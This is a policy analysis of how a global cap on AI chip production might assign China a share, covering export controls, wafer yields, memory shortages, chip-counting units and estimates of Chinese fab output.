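# China's share of a global limit on AI chip production

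## Background: AI chips, export controls and the idea of a production limit

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The largest AI developers use hundreds of thousands of them, and only a handful of companies can make them. For these reasons, some proposals to slow or halt frontier AI would have governments track AI chips and, in some versions, cap the number made worldwide each year.

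A worldwide cap on AI chip production would need a rule for dividing it among countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. China's chip factories, led by the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), make far fewer and use older machines, because the United States and its allies have withheld newer ones for years. Yet China has the second-largest AI industry, and a cap that left it out would not last long. No government has proposed such a cap, so the Chinese government's response to one can only be inferred.

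### How an AI chip is made

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 mm across. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto each wafer layer by layer, and between exposures other machines etch, coat and clean it. After about three months the wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies. The logic die is the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic, and designers often make it nearly as big as a lithography machine can print, around 800 square millimetres. About 65 whole dies of that size fit on a wafer.

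Some dies on a wafer will not work, because a speck of dust or a misaligned layer can ruin them. Large dies are more likely to have a fault than small ones. The fraction that works is called the yield. A wafer with 65 dies gives 52 good ones at a yield of 80% and 26 at 40%, so one fab can produce twice as many working dies as another from the same number of wafers. The industry measures fabs in wafers per month, which can mean either capacity (how many wafers a fab could start) or output (how many it does start). The gap between the two is widest when a fab is new.

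A logic die also needs memory that can supply data as fast as the die uses it. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked and wired together vertically. Packaging mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a common base. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished chips. For example, a company with 10,000 good logic dies and enough HBM for 6,000 chips can finish only 6,000. Since finished chips differ considerably in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, released in 2022.

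Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, though the names stopped matching any length on the chip long ago. A 5 nm-class process packs transistors more tightly than a 7 nm-class one, and a chip made with it can do more work for the same area and electricity.

Chinese fabs can't make the newest generations of chips mainly because they lack extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. EUV uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print much finer features in a single exposure than the deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography these fabs have, which in its most advanced form uses 193 nm light. A fab with only DUV can still reach 7 nm-class density, and with more difficulty 5 nm-class, by splitting one fine pattern into several coarser ones and exposing the wafer once for each. Each extra exposure adds machine time and cost, and it also adds a chance of misalignment,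 which tends to lower yield.

SMIC uses repeated exposure to make Huawei's Ascend 910C, a 7 nm-class AI chip, in a process it calls N+2, according to Eastland (2026), in *是时候重估中芯国际了* ("It is time to revalue SMIC"), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. Eastland lists the method's high cost and thin margins among investors' main worries about the company. Most of SMIC's business is still in older processes, and its prices reflect that. In the first half of 2026 it earned about $2,174 per 300 mm wafer, compared with about $8,940 at TSMC. Outsiders cannot tell how much of SMIC's revenue comes from AI chips, because the company does not report it separately. China also has Huawei-linked fabs, meaning fabs that Huawei reportedly owns, funds or directs technically, whoever their registered owners are.

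### The export controls

China lacks EUV machines because of export controls. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept it from shipping any to China since 2019. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send American goods and technology without a licence. The department said it would by default refuse licences for equipment needed specifically to make chips at 10 nm and below.

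Those measures applied to one machine and one company, but in October 2022 the department imposed controls on the whole sector. It restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips, including logic chips at the 14 and 16 nm generations or finer. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese fabs make such chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the controls have widened progressively since that month, "albeit in fits and starts". The Netherlands later began to require export licences for the more capable DUV machines too.

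In December 2024 the Commerce Department also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. South Korean and American companies dominate HBM production, so the rule left Chinese chip designers largely dependent on their stockpiles and on what Chinese memory makers could learn to produce. Since then, Chinese AI chipmakers have faced separate shortages of logic dies and HBM.

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns chips that never enter China. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), presents the rule as a way to stop such rentals from circumventing the limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's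 term for AI.) The rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

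Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s in one data centre or a group of linked data centres, far fewer than in the clusters that train frontier models.

The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The bureau presumes that an advanced logic die made by a foreign fab for an outside designer is a restricted data-centre chip. The rule removes some of the ways designers in China and other restricted places could overcome that presumption, which affects production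 more directly than the licence requirement does. Chinese designers that cannot get dies from foreign fabs have to use domestic ones.

None of this affects SMIC's machines, but it probably raises demand for the chips they make. Eastland expects the rule to speed up China's replacement of foreign computing power with domestic, and cites Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as an example of how large technology companies view it. Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 because it fears it won't get enough chips, and it is putting more into domestic suppliers. The controls therefore limit what Chinese fabs can make while increasing Chinese demand for it.

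### What a production limit would be

A production quota is the part of a global limit allotted to one state or producer. Negotiators calculate it from a baseline, which is a past, present or assumed level of output. The most obvious baseline is each country's output when the agreement starts. A country has a frozen share if its quota stays fixed at its proportion of world output on that date. Any term that lets the quota rise afterwards is called growth room.

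Suppose, for illustration, that the world makes 100 units of AI chips a year, of which China makes 5, and an agreement cuts the total to 40. If China's share is frozen at 5%, it can make 2 a year. The quota applies to new chips, not those already installed. But AI chips wear out or fall out of use within a few years, so if the limit lasts, Chinese-made chips will eventually be 5% of all installed AI chips. A frozen share would prevent China from raising that proportion by building fabs, as it could hope to do before the agreement.

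A limit on chip production would not necessarily limit how many chips a country owns, because a country with a small quota could import them. China can rely on imports less than most countries can, after four years of American restrictions on what it may buy.

A production limit of this kind appears in a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and that nobody should build it until the dangers are under control. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic)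 and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. They say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

Article VI of the draft requires each AI chip to be monitored from the fabrication of its HBM and logic dies through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until its installation in a declared facility. A fab that cannot be monitored must stop making AI chips until it can be. The article's seventh paragraph allows the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, to limit the world's total annual production. The limits are supposed to leave room for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications".

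The stated reason for this power is the risk of breakout, which is Scher and colleagues' term for an attempt by one party to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. A state that withdraws from the treaty keeps the chips and fabs on its territory, and the more it has of both, the less time the others have to react. A cap on annual output slows the growth of the chip stock and removes the commercial reason to build spare fab capacity, but it leaves existing capacity in place. A fab that runs at half speed under a quota can run at full speed the week after its government withdraws.

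The draft also addresses that gap by controlling chipmaking equipment, which would place a heavy burden on China. Sales of finished AI chips within or between member states have a presumption of approval, but each sale of equipment needs the consensus of the Executive Council, even when buyer and seller are in the same country. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip lasts a few years while a fab can produce chips for many, and they worry that a country could join, build up a supply chain and then leave. Another article of the draft lists advances in chip fabrication among the research that the treaty would restrict.

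Together, these provisions would restrict China more than a quota alone. An American veto would cover sales of chipmaking tools to SMIC, including sales by Chinese toolmakers, which now need only Beijing's permission. China would have a matching veto over equipment for American fabs, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel already have EUV machines. Unless the council agreed otherwise, Chinese fabs would stay roughly at the process generation they had reached when the treaty began. The draft does not describe this as an aim, but it follows from applying the same rules to both sides when China's chip industry is less advanced.

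The draft does not set a share of the total for China or any other country, and Article VI gives no figure for world production. That is partly because the team was working on a different problem, whether anyone could monitor the supply chain. The team concluded that monitoring looks feasible because so few companies dominate the chain: Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes EUV machines, and two or three companies dominate HBM. The team mentions China's "emerging domestic supply chain" as a caveat. Treating it as a caveat may be fair for monitoring, but it is the main difficulty for a quota, because China's output is the least certain part of world production and China is the country that most wants its own production to grow.

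### Where the US-China talks stand

The two governments have started to talk about AI, though not about chip production. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The Washington summit in September produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word except that the Chinese State Council's version uses the name "AI Dialogue".

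The United States and China have not yet made clear what sort of incident would call for using their AI safety channel or what each would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, but said analysts thought working groups of this kind could keep disputes from escalating. By 11 November the dialogue had begun, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

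Trump and Xi held an hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to the news aggregator BigGo Finance, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but officials have spelled out less than that phrase suggests. The one concrete point in Bessent's account the next day was that both presidents agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

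Chips came up as a grievance, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counted AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the meeting left open. Bessent said that the "proper chip restrictions" were going into place. He also said that China, which can buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but nothing better, was trying to build up its own chip industry and was "probably many years behind". He did not sound like an official about to negotiate over the size of that industry. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where, AsiaOne reported, tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce await a decision. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

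As of early December 2026, neither government has proposed a production limit, and Washington is as much an immediate obstacle as Beijing. The American president objects to global AI regulation and so will not propose a global cap on AI chips. But presidents change their minds and leave office, and a serious AI accident could quickly change the politics of both countries. If Washington did propose a cap to Beijing, its first offer would probably be that every country keeps its current share of production. Would China accept a share based on its present output, and if not, what would it need?

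## What the quota counts: wafers, working dies, finished chips or computing power

China's share of current output depends on what negotiators count. They could count the wafers that fabs start for AI chips each year, the working logic dies from those wafers, or the finished chips. They could also add up the computing power of the finished chips, most likely in H100-equivalents.

### Chips and computing power

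The research organisation Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million. In computing power, Nvidia's chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's to 0.88 million. On these figures, Huawei accounts for about 20% of the two firms' combined output by number of chips but under 4% by computing power, because the average Nvidia chip counts as nearly four H100s and the average Huawei chip as about 0.6 of one.

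The comparison leaves out Google and AMD, as well as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers, so these figures are not shares of world output. The two firms also don't correspond neatly to two countries. Nvidia owns no fabs and has most of its dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, so a quota based on the place of manufacture would list most of Nvidia's output under Taiwan, which would be awkward in any treaty that Beijing signs. Many of Huawei's older chips also contain TSMC dies.

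If the agreement froze shares, the choice of unit would make little difference at first. Halving world output would leave Huawei with half as many chips and half the computing power. The unit matters once Beijing bargains for a round percentage, such as 10%. Counting only these two firms, 10% of the chips is 740,000, half of what Huawei makes now, while 10% of the computing power is 2.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what Huawei makes now. The unit also matters in later years, because each producer will try to increase whatever the agreement doesn't count.

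### From wafers to working dies

Under a wafer quota, the obvious thing to improve is yield. If defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, a die of area A collects A × D of them on average. The chance that it collects none is its yield, Y:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Yield therefore falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, the defect density D is about 0.0026 per mm², or one defect per 384 mm². At the same density, about 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

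The table below gives the formula's results for Huawei's two current AI chips. The third column allows for the partial dies lost around the wafer's edge.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Whole dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 (phone processor) | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

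These numbers are illustrative and a poor guide to SMIC's real yields. The 70% is an assumption, and the other figures in the last two columns are calculated from it. Real defects tend to cluster, which spares more large dies than the formula predicts, and designers can make some faulty dies usable by switching off the damaged part. SMIC also makes the two AI chips on different processes, N+2 for the 910C and the newer N+3 for the 950, which may have different defect densities.

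Still, the table helps explain why Huawei shrank the two logic dies in its AI chips from about 665 mm² each in the 910C to about 400 mm² each in the newer 950, even though this made the 950 slower. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while Huawei expects to get far more of the 950's from SMIC.

At the illustrative yields, one wafer provides the dies for 7 Ascend 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. A 950 counts as about 0.51 of an H100, and Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.79 for a 910C. A wafer therefore yields roughly 5.5 H100-equivalents as 910Cs or 13 as 950s. Under a wafer quota, Huawei could have more than doubled the computing power it produced from the same number of wafers by switching to the newer design.

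SMIC could also halve its defect density, which would raise the yield of the 400 mm² die from 35% to 59% and the number of working dies per wafer from 50 to 85. A fab that already has a yield of 80% has much less to gain, since even a perfect process would raise its output by only a quarter.

### Why equal wafers give unequal computing power

Even a working die from SMIC provides less computing power than one of the same size from TSMC, because SMIC can't pack transistors as tightly. Its N+3 process, the densest it has in mass production, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million.

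The SMIC figure is unusually reliable for this subject because it comes from cutting chips open. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Kirin 9030 phone processor for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis and measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a late version of its 7 nm-class process. TechInsights, a rival laboratory, also examined the Kirin 9030, and its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* describes N+3 as significantly less scaled than the leading commercial 5 nm processes. N+3 therefore belongs near the top of the 7 nm class.

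The difference is in efficiency as well as density. Ahmad and Wagner found that the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. They attribute this to both the process and Huawei's core designs. Lee (2026) likewise reported in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that density had improved but efficiency remained well behind.

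A rough comparison shows the combined effect of yield, density and design. Nvidia's B300 has two dies, each near the largest printable size, and a peak speed of 13.5 petaFLOPS in four-bit arithmetic (one petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second). The Ascend 950's peak is 2 petaFLOPS. At an illustrative yield of 80%, one TSMC wafer gives 52 working dies, enough for 26 B300s with a total of about 350 petaFLOPS. One SMIC wafer, at the illustrative 35% yield, gives 25 Ascend 950s with a total of 50 petaFLOPS. The wafer of B300s therefore provides about seven times as much computing power, even though TSMC makes the B300 on an older process than N3P.

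China therefore uses more wafers than its competitors per unit of computing power, so its share of the world's AI wafers must be larger than its share of computing power. How much larger depends on how many wafers SMIC and the Huawei-linked fabs start, which is disputed.

### Memory and the missing chips

A wafer quota reduces output only if wafers are what the producer is short of. Chinese AI chipmakers have been shorter of memory than of wafers. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate by the firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

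At two dies per chip, 1.5 million dies are enough for 750,000 chips. A wafer quota that halved the supply of dies would have left enough for 375,000, still more than Huawei had high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for. On that estimate, the quota would not have reduced the output of finished chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output much higher, at 800,000 chips, so the size of the surplus is doubtful. But it agrees that HBM supply limits Huawei's output, and expects this to continue for about two more years.

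Huawei has found several ways around the shortage, and Epoch AI added up the chips from each to get its estimate for 2026. The chip counts below are its medians. The last column converts them to H100 equivalents, counting each 910C as 0.79 of an H100 and each 950 as 0.51.

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
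| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Half of the chips contain no HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, which China can make in quantity. It has the same logic dies as the 950DT but moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second instead of 4. Huawei sells it for processing a user's prompt, where arithmetic matters more than memory speed. The two chips count the same in H100-equivalents, although the 950PR is much less useful for generating the answer.

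About 39% of the computing power comes from 910Cs that depend on foreign memory. Before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, Chinese firms bought around 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, subtracts what Huawei used in its late-2024 and 2025 chips, and calculates that the rest was enough for 280,000 more. It adds another 150,000 because memory smuggled in 2025 would have spared part of the stockpile. It expects Huawei to use up the remaining stockpile in 2026, so part of that year's output is a one-off.

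The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of this, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. It treats all of the unusual revenue growth at two distributors of Samsung memory as smuggling and converts it to volume at $15 a gigabyte. Prices inside China have since risen far above that. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, in which a Shenzhen broker said the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. For a 24-gigabyte stack, that is over $160 a gigabyte. Distributors sell earlier in the chain and presumably get less, but if they got even $45 a gigabyte, the estimated volume would fall by two thirds.

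The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may also be too high. Nearly all of that memory would have to come from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. According to Reuters' sources, CXMT still expected in late October to need up to two months to begin limited production of HBM3E, and only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix (Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*). The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that production has already begun in small quantities. A month after the Reuters report, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM without naming the supplier (Downing (2026), *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Some of the memory that Epoch AI assigns to Chinese factories could therefore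 be Korean.

CXMT's HBM output should grow quickly if the Chinese government insists on it. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that at the end of 2025 it had capacity for only about 5,000 HBM wafers a month, out of 265,000 for all its memory. They expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT has not published such a plan, and its share prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues built government pressure into their forecast because ordinary memory currently earns CXMT more and gives over three times as many bits per wafer.

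New HBM capacity also takes time to turn into chips. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the 30,000 wafers a month only in December, and that it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. Those two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If an agreement took effect in the middle of such an expansion, memory supply would limit chip output less each month.

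Prices also suggest that memory is the scarce part. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a card with one 950DT, up 20% to 50% from two months earlier, as HBM costs rose sharply, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon and two smaller firms made similar increases.

The danger for a quota is that surplus dies keep for years. A country allowed to start more wafers than it has memory for can store the working dies and turn them into chips when the memory arrives. Huawei has stockpiled dies before. McGuire notes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024, enough for almost 1.5 million chips, and that Huawei was still building chips from them afterwards. A wafer quota would look harmless to Beijing while memory was short, and would start to limit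 China's chip output only once CXMT's memory production caught up.

### Which unit each side would want

Washington would probably want to count computing power, because it determines how large a model a country can train and because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already measures undeclared clusters in H100s. Of the four units, this one would also make it hardest for China to get more computing power from the same quota. Higher yields, denser transistors and larger packages would all use up the quota faster, so China could not raise its share through better engineering.

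But someone would have to rate every chip, and the ratings could be disputed. The 910C, for example, has no native support for eight-bit arithmetic, the precision at which Epoch AI rates most chips, so Epoch AI compares its sixteen-bit speed with the H100's and gets 0.79. If only eight-bit speed counted under an agreement, and the 910C ran eight-bit arithmetic at its sixteen-bit speed, it would rate about 0.4. According to McGuire, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it to be 60% as good as an H100 in practice. Rating chips by memory bandwidth would change the result again. Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM is about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in computing power and 1.4% in bandwidth.

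A producer could also declare a low rating for a chip and raise it later. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export limits, is a degraded version of the H200, which has more than six times its processing power. Under a quota in H100-equivalents, a producer could sell six chips degraded this way with the quota needed for one H200. If the producer could reverse the slowdown, its real output would be six times what it declared, so inspectors would have to verify that it couldn't. They couldn't prevent better software from raising a chip's output. Epoch AI quotes a test in which the same Nvidia hardware produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens (pieces of text) a second per chip, depending on the program that ran the model.

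China would do better if the quota counted wafers. It would start with a larger share, because it needs more wafers for the same computing power, and it could then raise its output by improving its poor yields. TSMC would benefit too, since it keeps moving to denser processes. Epoch AI expects SMIC to improve at about the same pace and stay at roughly half of TSMC's density, so the density gains should roughly cancel out. Yield gains would still favor China, and American negotiators would know it. Both sides would find wafers attractive because the number a fab starts is easier to count than a chip's performance is to measure.

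A quota counted in finished chips would probably be a bad deal for Beijing, even though Huawei's 20% is much easier to defend at home than 4%. It would let each producer put as much as it can into every package, and TSMC is better at that than anyone in China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's next year, up from about 7 times now. If next year's ratio applied to everything the two firms made, 20% of the chips would amount to 1.4% of the computing power. Huawei plans to respond by stacking logic dies, and a chip quota would count each stack as one chip, while a quota in wafers or dies would count every layer.

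It can also be unclear when a chip is finished. Huawei has asked some customers to obtain their own HBM for its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, according to Stan's account of the report by The Information. If Huawei delivers the logic and a customer's contractor adds the memory, the agreement has to specify who made the chip and on what date. The same report describes smugglers exploiting a related gap in American rules, under which the treatment of a package containing a processor depends on the processor and not on the memory. The smugglers have packaging firms attach Samsung and SK Hynix HBM to processors too weak for any data centre, then ship the packages to Hong Kong, carry them over the border and melt the memory off. A quota that counted only powerful finished chips would miss these packages. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but the gap in the rules exists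 regardless of how much memory is smuggled through it.

Counting working dies would remove the advantage of improving yield and would include dies that go into storage. But the 950 has two 400 mm² dies and the B300 has two of about twice that area, and each chip would use two units of the quota, so every designer would have a reason to make dies as large as its yields allowed. Counting square millimetres of working silicon would fix this, though it would still ignore transistor density. Negotiators would also need a rule for dies that only partly work.

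No single unit covers all of this. The most defensible arrangement is probably a quota in computing power and a limit on how many unpackaged dies and spare HBM stacks each country may hold. Without that limit, a country could stay within its quota every year while accumulating the parts for a breakout. Beijing would have reason to resist both measures, because it would no longer benefit from better yields or be able to hold the stockpiles that would help it withstand the next round of export controls.

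### Phones and AI chips from the same fab

SMIC uses its N+3 process to make both the Kirin 9030 for Huawei's phones and the logic dies for Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chip. A fab can switch from one to the other by changing the masks, the patterned plates through which a lithography machine exposes the wafer. An agreement therefore has to specify how it treats phone chips.

The quota could count every wafer that a fab starts on an advanced process, so inspectors wouldn't need to check which chips are on it. But phone chips would use up China's quota for AI, and the rule would also count the processors that TSMC makes for Apple and most of the world's other phone brands. Neither government would accept a limit on phones in order to limit AI.

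The other option is to count only AI chips, which requires a test that separates them from other chips. American export law has one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave companies that make or package chips for outside designers procedures for showing that a chip is not restricted. One way is to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. If the package contains no HBM, the limit is 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

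This test easily separates SMIC's two products. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², which at N+3's density means about 16 billion transistors. The Ascend 950, with 800 mm² of logic, could have about 90 billion. Splitting the chip into smaller dies would not help Huawei, because the American rule counts all the transistors in the package, but it would make inspection harder. A 200 mm² die has about 23 billion transistors, and inspectors at the fab could not tell whether it will end up alone in a laptop or beside three others in a data centre, so they would have to follow it to the packaging plant.

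Large consumer chips are harder to tell apart from AI chips. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion transistors. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, an AI chip, has about the same number, and neither chip has HBM. No threshold based on transistors and HBM can separate the two, so inspectors would have to examine the designs to see how much of each die does the matrix arithmetic that AI needs and how fast each chip can exchange data with others of its kind. Huawei and Apple would both be reluctant to show inspectors their designs.

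Even a perfect test would leave the production line for phone chips available as reserve capacity. At the illustrative yields, ten million phone processors require about 32,000 wafers, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Those 32,000 wafers could instead produce the dies for about 800,000 Ascend 950s, more than half the number of AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If Beijing left the agreement, SMIC could start making those dies immediately and finish them about three months later. Huawei would then need memory for them, and for the 950PR it could use the same kind that goes into phones.

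## How much China makes, and why the estimates disagree

In early 2026, published estimates of China's advanced wafer production ranged from under 20,000 to about 50,000 a month. For Huawei's AI chips in 2025, a US official gave a ceiling of 200,000, while several analysts gave 700,000 or more. The estimates disagree partly because neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes the numbers, and partly because people use the same term for different things.

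### The producers

The chipmaker SMIC makes nearly all of China's 7 nm-class chips. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, knew of only one production line for them, which had been running at SMIC's SN2 plant in Shanghai since July 2021 (*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). Three people told the newspaper Nikkei Asia that SMIC has since been copying the process at its Beijing plants with help from its co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song (*China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, available on KrASIA). An executive told the newspaper that SMIC avoids describing any of its plants as "advanced".

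Hua Hong, a state-owned group and China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is the newest entrant. It can now make 7 nm-class chips and plans to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' sources cited in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei reportedly helped, and the AI chip designer Biren intends to use the line. Hua Hong may be using SMIC's process, but this is unconfirmed.

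The Huawei-linked fabs belong to several companies, some based in Shenzhen. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, counted nine: five belonging to SiEn, which an SMIC co-founder set up, and two each to PengXinWei and Pensun. Eight of them use 300 mm wafers. SiEn specialises in chips for connected devices and Pensun in chips for phones. PengXinWei has become a research base for Huawei with pilot lines for test production, according to Nikkei's sources. A fourth company, Dongguan Guangmao, dates from late 2023 and aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Huawei and the Dongguan city government back it. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources described only pilot lines and plans at these companies, not volume production.

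In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open by the end of 2026 and could together exceed SMIC's existing output from similar lines. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that it was unclear who owned the plants and that Huawei denied having plans for its own fabs.

Ownership is hard to establish from company registers. SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools and reportedly runs a plant beside Huawei's in Shenzhen, is registered as belonging to an investment company of the Shenzhen city government. But Sinocities, a newsletter on Chinese cities, pointed out that the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among SiCarrier's aliases. Assigning quotas to countries instead of companies would avoid the need to decide which record to believe, since all of the plants are in China.

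### How SMIC reaches 7 nm without EUV

A lithography machine can only print lines so close together. The limit applies to the half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k₁ depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so one exposure can't print lines less than about 72 nm apart, centre to centre.

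The tightest metal lines in SMIC's N+3 process are 32.5 nm apart, less than half of that. SMIC makes them by self-aligned quadruple patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026). The fab first prints lines 130 nm apart. It coats them with a thin film, etches the film away except on the sides of each line, and removes the lines. This leaves two thin walls per line, spaced 65 nm apart. Repeating the process on the walls halves the spacing again, to 32.5 nm. Further exposures cut the pattern into separate wires.

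Each cut has to line up with wires only about 16 nm wide. ASML is not allowed to sell China machines that align layers to better than 1.5 nm, while its newest machines achieve less than 1 nm, heise online reported. SemiAnalysis inferred from its teardown that SMIC also saves space by giving each transistor fewer fins (the raised strips that carry the current) and by placing contacts directly above the transistors' gates. Both techniques increase the risk of lower yield.

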